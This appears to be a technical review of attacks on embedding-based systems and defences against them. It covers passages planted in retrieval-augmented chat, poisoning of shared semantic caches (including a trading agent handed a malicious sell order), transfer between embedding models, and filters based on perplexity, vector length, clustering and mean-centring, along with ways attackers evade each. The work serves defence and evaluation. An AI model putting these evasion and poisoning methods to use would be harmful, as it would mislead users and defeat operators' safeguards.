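A crafted text that works in the laboratory could fail in a deployed system. The system may split documents into pieces before embedding them, its documents and its users' questions may differ from the ones the attacker prepared for, and the attacker may not know which embedding model it uses. Tests on whole systems cover each of these problems, but seldom all at once.

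### A chat application and a product search

Ben-Tov and Sharif reused ten passages from their laboratory tests, unchanged, against OpenWebUI, a popular program that lets a chatbot answer from the user's own documents. They had crafted the passages to match questions about Harry Potter, and each one opened with a claim that he is self-absorbed and doesn't deserve his fame. The document store held the seven Harry Potter books, with the passages inserted at random places in the first. OpenWebUI then split the books into pieces, which often mixed a planted passage with the novel's own text.

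For each question, OpenWebUI passes the three closest pieces to its language model, in this case GPT-4o-mini. These included a planted passage for 13 of 20 questions (65%), but for only one (5%) when the researchers planted the claim without the crafted text. Seven answers (35%) were negative about Harry Potter, compared with none when they planted the claim alone.

With 20 questions, the true retrieval rate could be from about 43% to 82%, and the true rate of negative answers from 18% to 57%. The questions may also have favoured the attacker. GPT-4 wrote them about how the books portray Harry Potter, and one was whether he is egotistic, which is very close to the planted claim. The printed example of a negative answer is fairly mild because it attributes the criticism to the retrieved text and adds that readers' opinions vary.

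The attack therefore withstood splitting and a new collection. The embedding model stayed the same, however, because OpenWebUI uses MiniLM by default and the researchers had crafted their passages for MiniLM. Many operators presumably keep such defaults, which gives an attacker white-box access without having to steal a model.

The product search was a harder test because the planted passages had to compete with other relevant ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif added 200 passages promoting real phone brands to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO, including direct answers to the kinds of questions shoppers ask. They then invented a brand and tried to get it into the top ten results on E5. Ten copies of its advertisement never reached the top ten, but ten passages with crafted text added to the advertisement did so for 76.2% of the test queries. The iPhone, whose keywords occur in about 115,000 passages, appeared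 in the top ten for 75.0%.

The advertisement is a joke that lists the phone's faults, such as deleting the owner's photos, so the search clearly wasn't ranking it on merit. But a language model wrote all the queries, and the attacker saw half of them. The other half, used for testing, may resemble the queries the attacker saw more closely than real shoppers' queries would.

### Planting a wrong answer in a semantic cache

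An attacker can plant an answer in a semantic cache, which reuses stored answers for similar questions, without being able to edit the cache, if many users share it. The attacker sends a malicious text whose embedding is close to that of a question someone else is likely to ask, and the cache stores the language model's response. When another user asks the question, the cache matches it to the attacker's text and returns that response.

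This is very similar to evading a filter that accepts only texts close to known safe ones. The malicious text has to be similar enough to a harmless question to pass a fixed threshold, and it still has to make the language model do what the attacker wants.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with 50 ordinary questions and a collection of 4,185 malicious instructions. Their attacker could send texts and observe the replies but had no access to the cache's embedding model, E5-small. The attacker crafted the texts using another model, BGE-small. The cache reused an answer when the cosine similarity reached 0.80. The researchers also tried the attack on caching services from AWS and Microsoft Azure.

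| Attack | Test cache: question matched | Test cache: malicious response returned | AWS: question matched | Azure: question matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple baseline | 36.2% | 33.7% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| New attack, tested directly on the target | 86.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 88.3% |
| New attack, tested on the attacker's own model first | 83.1% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 86.7% |

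About 93% of the matches also returned a malicious response (81.1/86.9). Moving a text close to a harmless question therefore removed little of its malicious effect, whereas the reworded prompt injections that Biswas tested lost half or more of theirs. One reason may be that the cache attack adds text without changing the malicious instruction. The attacker also needs the language model to comply only once, because the cache then returns the same response to everyone whose question matches.

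The consequences are more serious when a program acts on the cached response. In a test on choosing software tools, the attack matched 90.6% of requests, and the agent's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. (The paper's formal definition of the 3.2% figure contradicts this reading, but its discussion treats the figure as the remaining accuracy.) Zhang and colleagues also built a trading agent. In their demonstration, a user asked about market news and the agent returned a cached response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares.

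A separate cache for each user stops one user from planting answers for another, but it removes much of the benefit of caching because users can no longer reuse each other's answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler defence, adding a secret random string to every text before embedding it so that the attacker can't predict the vectors exactly. This lowered the match rate by 9.5 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on where the string went, but most of the attacks still worked.

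### Checking the answer as well as the question

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shared cache but adds a check on the response. When a new question matches a stored one, LaCache generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and embeds them. It returns the stored answer only if the embedding of that answer's first 20 tokens is similar enough. An attacker can craft the malicious text freely but has much less control over how the language model answers the other user's question.

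Their main test used the attack from Zhang and colleagues, this time with white-box access to the embedding model. Without a defence, 80% of the malicious texts that had produced the intended response also matched the target question. With LaCache, the reported rate was 0.00, rounded from 0.004 in a more detailed table, or about two of 475 texts. For a different attack, which wraps the user's question in malicious instructions, the rate ranged from 0% to 4% across four combinations of language model and embedding model. For the hardest variant, which supplies misleading background information, the rate fell from 97% to 14%.

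The check takes 68.6 milliseconds, or 108.5 without a faster method of generating the 20 tokens. Only questions that match a stored one incur this delay. LaCache also rejects some legitimate matches. In the default setup, the share of paraphrased questions that got a cached answer fell from 100% to 93%, and to about 88% when the paraphrases had different conversational openings. In four estimated workloads, the cache kept 73% to 97% of its savings in computing cost.

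These drawbacks seem reasonable, but the new check also compares embeddings, so it too can accept a false answer whose embedding is close to that of the correct one. Liang and colleagues give two examples: that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level. Their similarities to the correct answers are 0.824 and 0.827. LaCache's threshold for those models is 0.70, so it would accept both. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee covers only answers that differ clearly in meaning, and argue that subtler misinformation is harder to plant and of limited use to an attacker. This argument is hard to accept for something like a medicine's dose, where a small change in the text could do serious harm.

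The researchers also tested attackers who know about LaCache. One tried to match both the question and the opening of the answer, and all 200 attempts failed. But only 13 of those texts matched the question, so most failed before reaching LaCache's check. A version based on the wrapped questions is a better test of that check, because 137 of its 200 texts matched the question. Four passed both checks.

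Another adaptive attack, which puts the malicious content after the part of the answer that LaCache reads, succeeded in 17% of 200 attempts. A version without text crafted to move the embedding succeeded in 15%, because it contained the user's question and so was sometimes already close enough to match. Adding the crafted text made a match certain but reduced the share of attempts that produced the intended response from 97% to 33.5%. Disguising the text can therefore undermine an attack that needs a response in a particular form.

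In 29 of the 34 successful cases, the response gave the correct answer before the malicious content, and the two often contradicted each other. The researchers take this as a sign that the attack is implausible. A person might well notice the contradiction, but a trading agent that carries out any order it finds in a response probably would not.

### Other collections, and search by keyword

Documents that an attacker plants in a search system have to outrank others in the collection to be retrieved. *Semantic Chameleon* tests an attack that uses two documents, a mostly harmless one and one with the malicious instructions, and counts a retrieval as successful if both are returned. Both reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) on a collection of 67,941 question-and-answer pages about computer security.

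The paper also requires stealth, meaning the documents rarely appear for harmless queries, and only three of the 50 attacks met both conditions. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, all 25 attacks were retrieved, but the planted documents also appeared for more than 90% of harmless queries on average. The paper counts this as complete failure and concludes that the collection itself is a defence. But it is a defence only if somebody notices and removes the documents. The sample also had only 2,000 articles, so it contained little other text about security to compete with the planted documents.

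Hybrid retrieval combines embedding similarity with a keyword score. The keyword score in *Semantic Chameleon* is BM25, a standard formula that rewards documents for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. If v is a document's embedding score and b its keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query, then

score = αv + (1 − α)b

With α at 0.7, a planted document with a perfect embedding score but none of the query's words gets 0.70. A genuine document with an embedding score of 0.7 and a keyword score of 0.9 gets 0.76 and ranks above it. On the security pages, hybrid retrieval reduced successful retrievals from 19 of 50 to none at all three weights tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7).

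Those attackers had optimised only the embedding score. When the attack targeted both scores, the two documents were retrieved in all 25 trials at every weight. The paper calls this a partial circumvention with 20% to 44% success, and says hybrid retrieval still makes attacks harder than plain embedding search, where 38% succeeded. But the 38% counts every attack that achieved retrieval, while the 20% to 44% counts only those that were also stealthy. By the stricter measure, the original attack on plain embedding search succeeded only 6% of the time. The adaptive attack was tested on a sample of 2,000 documents, which made retrieval easier, so the two tests don't show how much protection remains. Hybrid retrieval clearly stops attacks that target only the embedding score, but there is little evidence that it stops attacks designed for both scores.

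Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the language model will follow the planted instructions. In a separate test, the researcher gave the documents directly to five language models in 15 scenarios. The share of responses containing the attack's instructions ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. If a model's response didn't depend on which attacks were retrieved, a 38% retrieval rate would give overall success of about 18% to 35%. These figures may overstate the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted as compromised in nine of the scenarios, but a language model judge flagged a safety violation in only one.

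The paper also includes the small test on a security company's 156,777 documents. Passages crafted for a different model and collection were never retrieved, while passages crafted for the right model always ranked first or second. The researcher loaded the documents, which were public, into a test system, so this wasn't an attack on the company's own service.

The test had only three scenarios, too few to prove much. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time would fail in all three in about 6% of such tests, and one that succeeds half the time would succeed in all three in one test out of eight. The paper calls the case study illustrative, not conclusive.

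### Why the findings on transfer disagree

In contrast to the complete failure on the company's documents, Zhang and colleagues found that 49.8% to 86.9% of their cache attacks worked on a model other than the one used to craft them, across every pairing of four small embedding models. The success rate was 79% to 87% between MiniLM and GTE and between E5 and BGE, and 50% to 60% for all other combinations. In their main experiment, they crafted texts on BGE and attacked E5, the most favourable combination, so the 86% success rate the paper highlights is close to a best case for an attacker without the target model. The average over all 12 combinations of different models is 64%.

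Liang and colleagues also measured transfer from a BGE model, using the texts from the attack that hides its malicious content late in the answer. They tested only whether a text matched the question, not whether it passed LaCache's later check on the answer. They set each target model's threshold so that all 500 paraphrased questions still matched.

| Target model | Zhang and colleagues: threshold | Zhang and colleagues: matched | Liang and colleagues: threshold | Liang and colleagues: matched |
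|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.80 | 50.7% | 0.617 | 23.0% |
| gte-small | 0.80 | 56.1% | 0.904 | 59.5% |
| e5-small-v2 | 0.80 | 86.9% | 0.888 | 38.5% |

The threshold probably explains much of the difference for E5. E5 models tend to give unrelated texts a high similarity, so a threshold of 0.80 is loose. An operator could apparently raise it to 0.888 without losing ordinary paraphrases. The threshold can't explain the result for MiniLM, because Liang and colleagues used a much looser one there and still saw less transfer. The two teams crafted different kinds of text on BGE models of different sizes, which may account for the rest of the difference.

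Another reason transfer is harder against search systems is that a crafted text must compete with genuine documents on the subject for a place in the top ten. A text that loses some of its similarity on an unfamiliar model may miss the top ten but still pass a cache's fixed threshold. This is consistent with the mostly weak transfer in the retrieval experiments, although the fluent passages in *VerTox* transferred well.

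Like a semantic cache, an embedding filter uses a fixed threshold, so the cache results are probably a better guide than the retrieval results to how well a filter would work. They suggest that keeping the embedding model secret stops some attacks, but many still succeed. Secrecy helps more if the operator chooses a model unrelated to the popular open ones and sets the threshold for that model instead of copying a common default.

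### Evidence from outside research

The strongest evidence about commercial systems comes from the AWS and Azure tests, in which Zhang and colleagues acted as both attacker and victim. Researchers also staged the tests involving the trading agent, the invented phone brand and the security company's documents. None of these experiments involved a real attacker, so they can't show how often attackers use text crafted to mislead an embedding model or how much damage such attacks do.

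Such attacks could also be hard to recognise. A user who gets a wrong answer from a poisoned cache may take it for an ordinary mistake by the language model. To find the cause, an operator would have to compare the question with the stored text it matched. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that nobody is attempting these attacks.

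## Defences that look for signs of manipulation

Text crafted to move an embedding often differs from ordinary text in ways unrelated to its subject. It may read as gibberish or have an unusually long vector, and documents planted for the same purpose may resemble each other more than genuine ones do. A defence can look for these signs without judging what the text means. But an attacker who knows which sign a defence looks for can try to remove it, so the defence's value depends on how much removing the sign weakens the attack.

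### Perplexity

Gibberish is the easiest sign to check for because it has a high perplexity. Song and colleagues measured how much genuine text a perplexity filter would discard if it caught 90% of their collisions. They scored the texts with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and set a separate threshold for each dataset. The table shows the share of genuine text discarded. The middle column is for a third kind of collision, which reads as nonsense but has a low perplexity.

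| Dataset | Unconstrained collisions | Low-perplexity nonsense | Fluent collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, Microsoft collection | 0.0% | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Paraphrases, Quora questions | 0.0% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| Document retrieval | 0.8% | 29.3% | 13.7% |
| Response suggestion | 5.2% | 76.5% | 93.8% |
| Summarization | 3.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% |

The perplexity filter catches unconstrained collisions while discarding little genuine text, but on fluent ones it can do worse than random blocking. Blocking 90% of texts at random would catch 90% of collisions and discard 90% of genuine text. To catch 90% of fluent collisions in the Microsoft and response suggestion data, the filter had to discard more than 90% of genuine text, so GPT-2 tended to assign lower perplexity to the fluent collisions than to real sentences. This makes sense because a language model helped choose the words of the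 collisions, while people write sentences full of names and odd phrasing.

Even the best result for fluent collisions, 13.7%, would mean losing 137,000 documents from a collection of a million. Catching only 80% of the collisions reduces the loss only slightly, to 10.9%, and on the Microsoft data the loss is still 89.2%.

The middle column shows that perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it makes sense. A person would reject this kind of nonsense immediately, but the filter can't remove most of it without discarding a lot of genuine text.

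Ben-Tov and Sharif set their threshold at the highest perplexity among benign passages, so the filter discarded no genuine text. Even this lenient filter removed their standard passages. They then tried three versions of the attack that produced passages with perplexities in the normal range. When they aimed ten passages at one concept on the E5 model, all three versions kept most of their success after filtering. A stricter threshold would presumably stop more of them, but the collision results suggest that it could also discard more genuine text.

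Surrounding garbled text with ordinary prose also helps to hide it, because a text's perplexity is a geometric mean over its tokens. If half the tokens have a perplexity of 2,000 and the other half 20, the whole text has a perplexity of √(2,000 × 20) = 200. An operator could score short stretches separately, but this makes false alarms more likely on long documents, because any stretch could trigger one.

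A perplexity filter is useful mainly against attackers who don't know about it or don't bother to write fluently. The harmful prompts with a benign framing that got past Reflex-Guard may contain no garbled text for the filter to detect. Legitimate prompts often include code, tables or typing errors, so a low threshold would probably block many of them.

### Vector length

In search systems that rank documents by dot product, greater vector length helps an attacker, so crafted passages tend to have much longer vectors than genuine ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that removes any passage whose vector is longer than the longest genuine one.

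In a test on Contriever-MS with ten passages aimed at one concept, the original attack reached nearly every query without the filter, and the filter stopped it. A version that kept its vectors shorter still reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries after filtering, compared with about 0% for older attack methods.

A filter that removes passages with long vectors forces the attacker to use shorter ones, which must point closer to the query's direction to rank as highly. Suppose a query vector has length 1 and a passage needs a dot product of 1.2 to enter the top ten. A passage vector of length 3 needs a cosine of only 0.4 with the query. If the filter limits length to 1.5, the required cosine rises to at least 0.8.

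An attacker can achieve a cosine of 0.8 with a single known query, but doing so for a whole subject is harder because one vector can't be that close to many different queries at once. A passage that meets the length limit would then match only the queries closest to it. Attackers face the same constraint when a system uses cosine similarity from the start.

The figure of 9.6% probably understates what a better attack could do. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that attackers can improve the balance between length and success. Their results on models that use cosine similarity also suggest the figure is low, because length gives no advantage on those models and ten passages still did much better than 9.6%. Contriever-MS may differ from those models in other ways, but there is no obvious reason why limiting length should make it so much safer.

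Most embedding filters compare texts by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so an attacker has no reason to lengthen the vector and a check for overly long vectors finds nothing. The check may also fail to protect a classifier that doesn't rescale its embeddings, because an attacker can benefit from making the vector shorter. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 solves both problems and needs no threshold.

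### Documents that resemble each other

An attacker who plants several documents to support the same false answer may leave a sign that only appears when the documents are compared. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 cases, with 100 questions for each combination of three existing attacks and three question collections. In 896 of them, the planted documents were closer to each other on average than to the benign documents retrieved with them. All four exceptions came from one combination of attack and collection.

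Their defence, also called GuardRAG, looks for a tight group among the documents retrieved for a question and removes it before the language model sees them. One test question asks what title a football statistics organisation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The correct answer is the world's best goalkeeper, but five planted documents call him the best defender. GuardRAG works through the question as follows:

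1. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five and removes near-duplicates, defined as pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
2. It measures how far each document's embedding lies from its nearest neighbour. These distances are between 0.32 and 0.36 for the planted documents and at least 0.61 for the others.
3. It finds the largest gap in the sorted distances and puts its limit in the middle, at about 0.49. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.88.
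4. It groups documents using that limit. The five planted documents form one group and the others remain separate.
5. It removes the most suspicious group, and the language model answers correctly.

GuardRAG considers only groups of at least three documents and removes at most one group per question. If a group has n documents, it rates the group by

suspicion = relevance × log(n + 1) / spread

where relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the group's centre, and spread is the average distance of the documents from that centre. Large, compact groups that closely match the question therefore score highest.

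GuardRAG worked well against the existing attacks. In one test with three planted documents per question, 74% of answers contained the attacker's false claim when the system retrieved ten documents without a defence, compared with 3% with GuardRAG. The share containing the correct answer rose from 26% to 86%.

But genuine documents about the same fact also resemble each other. In another example, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted documents gave the wrong county, and four genuine ones gave the right one. All nine were similar enough to form one group, so GuardRAG removed them all and left only an irrelevant page of apartment listings. The language model still answered correctly, presumably from memory.

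Jiao and colleagues also tested this problem with no attack present, by adding reworded versions of correct documents. GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the benign documents, compared with 11.4% in ordinary retrieval, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Agreement among sources can be a sign of manipulation or of a well-established fact, and the sources' embeddings don't show which.

They tried two attackers who adapted to the defence. The first split five planted documents into two groups with different content. GuardRAG reduced this attack's success from 76% to 6%, but the test seems weak. GuardRAG can remove only one group per question, yet it removed 99% of the planted documents, so it must nearly always have put the supposedly different documents in the same group.

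The second attacker knew the defence and used its responses to choose documents that were less alike. Without GuardRAG, this attack succeeded 77% of the time, so varying the documents did not weaken it. With GuardRAG, it succeeded 23% of the time. The attacker chose from a small set of prepared documents, and an attacker who wrote new documents in response to the defence might do better.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) uses similar signs in a defence called RAGDefender. It estimates how many retrieved documents are malicious, then selects that number of the documents most similar to each other. For questions that a single document can answer, it splits the documents into two groups and uses the size of one group as the estimate. It uses the larger group if most of the documents contain more than half of the most important words in the retrieved set, and the smaller group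 otherwise. For questions that require several documents, it counts the documents that are unusually similar to the rest.

In one test with four malicious documents for every genuine one, RAGDefender reduced the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini model from 89% to 2%. Two earlier defences left it at 69% and 24%. RAGDefender makes no extra calls to a language model, which made it about 12 times as fast as one of the earlier defences.

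Its rule for single-document questions always splits the documents into two groups and treats the size of one as the number of malicious documents, so it estimates at least one even when every document is genuine. This matters little when attackers have planted most of the retrieved documents, but most real searches presumably return no planted documents.

Kim and colleagues include adaptive evasion among the threats that RAGDefender should withstand. An attacker who varied the wording and embeddings of the planted documents would weaken the signs RAGDefender uses, because fewer documents would share the important words and none would be unusually similar to the rest.

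### Documents that don't form a group

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack whose planted documents have widely dispersed embeddings. The attacker cannot access the weights of the search system's embedding model or the language model, and relies on the attack transferring from another embedding model.

Their main test of clustering used TrustRAG, an earlier defence that removes unusually tight groups of documents and documents that conflict with the language model's own knowledge. They compared it with a simple check that removes documents containing a near copy of the user's question, which many attacks include to make their documents rank higher. The table shows how often each attack produced the intended false answer on HotpotQA, a question-answering collection based on Wikipedia, with Llama 3.1 8B as the language model.

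| Attack | Planted documents per question | Success against TrustRAG | Success against the question check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 30.0% | 5.5% |
| CorruptRAG | 10 | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 29.1% | 75.2% |
| CamoDocs with the question added | 10 | 10.4% | 7.8% |

Dispersing the documents' embeddings weakens this sign of manipulation but does not remove it. Without the dispersal step, CamoDocs succeeded against TrustRAG only 11.5% of the time, and with random word changes in place of that step, it succeeded 16.3% of the time. Still, TrustRAG stopped more CamoDocs attacks in the main test than any of the other six defences, against which CamoDocs succeeded between 53% and 76% of the time. On two other question collections, the full attack succeeded against TrustRAG only 9.1% and 15.6% of the time with the same language model.

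An attacker can also avoid forming a group by planting only one document. CorruptRAG did slightly better against TrustRAG with one document than CamoDocs did with ten, and planting more copies made CorruptRAG much less successful. GuardRAG has the same weakness, because it never removes a group of fewer than three documents. CorruptRAG shows that one document can be enough for an attack to succeed, although it might influence the final answer less than several would.

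The two checks in the table complement each other. CorruptRAG's single document gets past clustering but contains the question. The CamoDocs documents don't contain the question, and adding it to them makes both defences effective again. Running both checks would therefore stop most of the older attacks, although CamoDocs would still succeed in up to 29% of cases.

A perplexity filter might catch some of the remaining documents. The CamoDocs documents had an average GPT-2 perplexity of about 400, even after a step to make them more readable, whereas ordinary prose usually scores well below 100. But that step almost halved the average without reducing the attack's success, so an attacker could probably lower the perplexity further.

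TrustRAG can also make answers much less accurate. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, which asks about invented news events so that a language model can't answer from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. The model scored 3.3% with no documents. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed 12.8% of documents, and accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%.

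Clustering may not be the main reason for TrustRAG's loss of accuracy on NeoQA, because accuracy never rose above 12.6% when the researchers varied how tight a group had to be before TrustRAG removed it. TrustRAG also removes documents that conflict with the model's knowledge, and this step may be discarding reports of events the model has never encountered. GuardRAG has no such step, so it would probably lose less accuracy.

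NeoQA exposes a weakness in how researchers test these defences. Llama 3.1 8B answered 37.2% of the HotpotQA questions without documents. A defence can therefore discard useful evidence with little effect on measured accuracy, as GuardRAG did with the question about Macungie. Jiao and colleagues used HotpotQA and two other well-known collections, so their accuracy figures may hide some of this damage. The main tests of CamoDocs don't include GuardRAG or RAGDefender, so it is unclear how well either would handle its dispersed documents.

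### Why clustering can't judge a single prompt

A safety filter usually has to judge one prompt on its own, so it cannot use clustering, which compares the distances among several texts. It can still measure the prompt's distance from stored attacks or safe texts, but this only shows where the prompt's embedding lies, which is what the attacker has manipulated.

An operator could compare the embeddings of a user's prompts over time. If someone sends 50 rewordings of one request, the embeddings will probably form a tight cluster, whether or not any of the prompts passes the filter. But people also reword harmless questions when they don't like the answer, and an attacker can test wordings elsewhere and send only the best one. Clustering is more useful for protecting a filter's store of safe examples, where somebody might have planted several similar entries to enlarge the region the filter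 treats as benign.

### Stability and shape

Some signs of manipulation can be measured from a single text. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, a method for detecting altered text, masks important words one at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. For example, masking any important word in an ordinary prompt might move the embedding by a cosine distance of about 0.03, while masking one word in a suspicious prompt might move it by 0.15. The suspicious prompt's embedding depends heavily on that word, which may have been added to mislead the model.

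This should work best when an attacker has changed only a few words. If the influence is spread over many words, removing one has little effect. Take a simplified model in which the embedding is the plain average of n token vectors of length 1, and removing a token leaves the others unchanged. If m is the average and v is the removed vector, the average moves by

(m − v)/(n − 1)

The length of this change can't exceed 2/(n − 1), which is about 0.02 for a text of 100 tokens. Real embedding models are less predictable, because masking one word also changes the vectors of the words around it. But the calculation suggests that a long benign framing could look stable even though it has moved the text's embedding into the benign region.

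The method is also slower than an ordinary embedding filter. Testing ten words requires ten extra embeddings per prompt, although a system can compute them in parallel.

CurvaLID, a detector for adversarial prompts, uses measures of shape, including curvature. If each word of a prompt is a point in the embedding space, the prompt traces a path from word to word, and curvature describes how sharply that path turns over a given distance. The path through a jumble of unrelated words might turn more sharply than the path through ordinary prose.

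The other measure is local intrinsic dimension, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If the number of neighbours within a distance r is proportional to r^d, the local dimension is d. Doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 4 on a flat surface (d = 2) and by 8 in three-dimensional space (d = 3). An embedding may contain hundreds of numbers, but the texts around a point usually vary in far fewer independent ways. A crafted prompt may lie in a region where the local dimension is unusual.

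Stability and shape don't directly measure intent. A fluent harmful request may have the same curvature as a fluent harmless one, and an unusual but legitimate prompt, such as a poem or a list of chemical names, may look suspicious. High detection rates on existing attacks would not settle how well these methods work, since perplexity filters also do well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. A harder test would use an attacker who can calculate the same measures and keeps rewriting the prompt until its values look normal.

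## Defences that change the embedding model or retrain the detector

An operator can change the embeddings or the detector so that a manipulated text still looks malicious, rather than search for signs of manipulation. The change that takes the least compute is mean-centring, which doesn't require training the embedding model.

### Subtracting the average embedding

Mean-centring removes the shared component that anisotropy adds to every embedding. The operator estimates the average embedding ē from a sample of ordinary text, subtracts it from each text's embedding e, and rescales the result to length 1:

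ẽ = (e − ē) / ‖e − ē‖

In the earlier worked example, every ordinary text has the embedding 0.837m + 0.548s, where m is the shared direction and s is the direction of the text's own meaning. Averaging the embeddings of many unrelated texts cancels out their meanings, so ē is 0.837m. Subtracting ē from an ordinary text's embedding and rescaling leaves s, and the similarity between unrelated texts falls from 0.70 to 0.

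The manipulated text had the embedding 0.95m + 0.312s. Centring subtracts 0.837m, which leaves 0.113m + 0.312s, or 0.34m + 0.94s after rescaling, so the text's cosine similarity to its own meaning is 0.94. Before centring, the manipulation lowered the harm score from 0.95 to 0.85, below the threshold of 0.90. After centring, the text is at a distance of 0.06 from the harmful centre and 1 from the benign one, so the same formula gives a score above 0.99 and the filter blocks the text.

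The operator also has to choose new thresholds, because centring changes similarity scores. In the example, centring lowers the similarity between two ordinary texts from 0.80 to 0.33. If the operator kept the old threshold, a filter that compares texts with known attacks would miss many rewordings of those attacks. A trained classifier would need retraining on centred embeddings.

This calculation assumes that the manipulation left s unchanged. If it also turned s by 60 degrees, the text's similarity to its original meaning would be only 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47, and centring couldn't recover the rest. Centring also works less well when the text is pushed further towards m. A text at 0.99m + 0.141s has a similarity of only 0.68 to s after centring, because rescaling also magnifies what is left of the shared component.

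An attacker who targets one safe text doesn't need the shared direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif's planted passages ranked first for every known query even on aMPNet, where queries and unrelated statements already had an average similarity of about 0. Centring would presumably change little in such a model.

### What the test of centring found

Liang and colleagues found that small additions to a text could bring embedding classifiers close to chance. They tested centring on sentence-t5-base with the same three classifiers. Centring restored most of the lost AUC, and in some cases all of it, and also raised the AUC on unaltered texts. They report these gains only as curves for one embedding model, so it is hard to say how large the gains are or whether other models would benefit as much.

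The improvement on unaltered texts probably comes from the rescaling rather than from removing the constant vector, which a logistic regression classifier can already cancel out by adjusting its constant b. In the worked example, the meaning component grows from 0.548 to 1, so differences between texts become almost twice as large. Classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights can use larger differences more easily.

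Liang and colleagues also tried standardisation, which subtracts the average and divides each number in the embedding by its standard deviation. They conclude that it gave little protection and sometimes lowered the AUC, although they write in one figure caption that it does defend against the attack. They argue that this happens because ordinary embeddings vary very little along the shared direction, so dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the component that the attacker changed. This explanation works best if the shared direction lies mostly along a few of the embedding's numbers, because standardisation rescales each number separately.

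The test did not include an attack adapted to centring. An attacker who knows about the defence can apply the same formula and look for text that misleads the filter after centring. Liang and colleagues claim only that centring can remove the risk from the additions they had already found. Li and colleagues found no consistent gain in robustness when they trained a retriever to spread its vectors more evenly, which is some evidence against expecting more from centring.

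### Cleaning up rare vocabulary

Liang and colleagues suspect that rarely used tokens are part of the problem. A model's token vectors start at random positions, and training moves the common ones to useful positions. Rare tokens get few updates, so their vectors stay close to where they started and may distort the embedding of any text containing those tokens.

They suggest leaving misspellings, markup, tokenisation errors and rare foreign words out of the vocabulary. For an existing model, they suggest resetting the vectors of such tokens to the average token vector, or to the vector for unknown words, and then training the model a little further. They tested neither proposal.

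Cleaning would make the attacker's job harder only if rare tokens were the main way to move an embedding, but common words can move one too. It could also make the model worse at languages that were scarce in its training data, and an operator might then block more legitimate prompts from people who speak those languages.

### Training on manipulated examples

In adversarial training, developers train a model on manipulated examples with the correct labels. If a share α of the training signal comes from these examples, the model minimises

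loss = α × (loss on manipulated examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples)

When α is 0, this is ordinary training. A larger α gives manipulated examples more weight, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones.

Developers can create adversarial training examples by changing embeddings directly. Suppose a logistic regression classifier has the weights (2, −1, 0.5), and developers let each number in an embedding change by up to 0.1. The worst change for the classifier lowers the first and third numbers and raises the second, which reduces z by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. For a malicious text with a z of 0.2, this lowers z to −0.15 and the probability of harm from 0.55 to 0.46. Training on the changed embedding, still labeled malicious, teaches the classifier to leave a wider margin around known attacks.

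This is fast, but as with the edit in the worked example, there may be no text that produces the changed vector. Changing one word alters many of the embedding's numbers together, in a pattern that depends on the model, so small changes chosen separately for each number may not match any word change. Training on impossible attacks can therefore make the classifier less accurate. The classifier can also miss attacks that could occur, because a thorough rewording may move the embedding much further than the changes used in training.

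The alternative is to have a language model rewrite known attacks and then embed the results. Every example is then a real text, but the rewrites aren't targeted at the wordings the detector is most likely to misclassify. Generating and embedding many rewrites also takes more compute than changing vectors.

### Protection against one attack but not another

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training on three types of model. The most relevant model here is a retriever that embeds each text separately. They trained versions of it on different manipulations and attacked each version in several ways.

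The table's word swap column gives the average number of edits needed to make an irrelevant passage rank first. The attacker used a language model to suggest plausible replacements. The next column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score at all. Search quality is a standard measure of ranking, here out of 100.

| Manipulation used in training | Word swaps needed | Inserted sentence raised the score | Search quality |
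|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Simple character and word changes | 38.5 | 29.5% | 57.4 |
| Token swaps | 35.2 | 30.2% | 56.8 |
| Perturbed token vectors | 36.2 | 28.2% | 58.1 |
| Inserted content | 33.9 | 10.2% | 57.0 |
| Paraphrases | 34.1 | 29.6% | 57.3 |
| All except paraphrases | 44.0 | 10.4% | 57.7 |

Training on token swaps hardly reduced the success of inserted sentences, and training on inserted content did not help against word swaps. Combining the methods worked best overall and did not reduce search quality. Training on paraphrases, which taught the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, helped very little.

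Even after the combined training, every word-swap attempt eventually succeeded, though it took 44 swaps on average instead of 34. Tamber and colleagues point out that they gave the attacker a large budget so that they could measure such differences. A smaller budget would make the models look safer, but a real attacker may not be limited to one.

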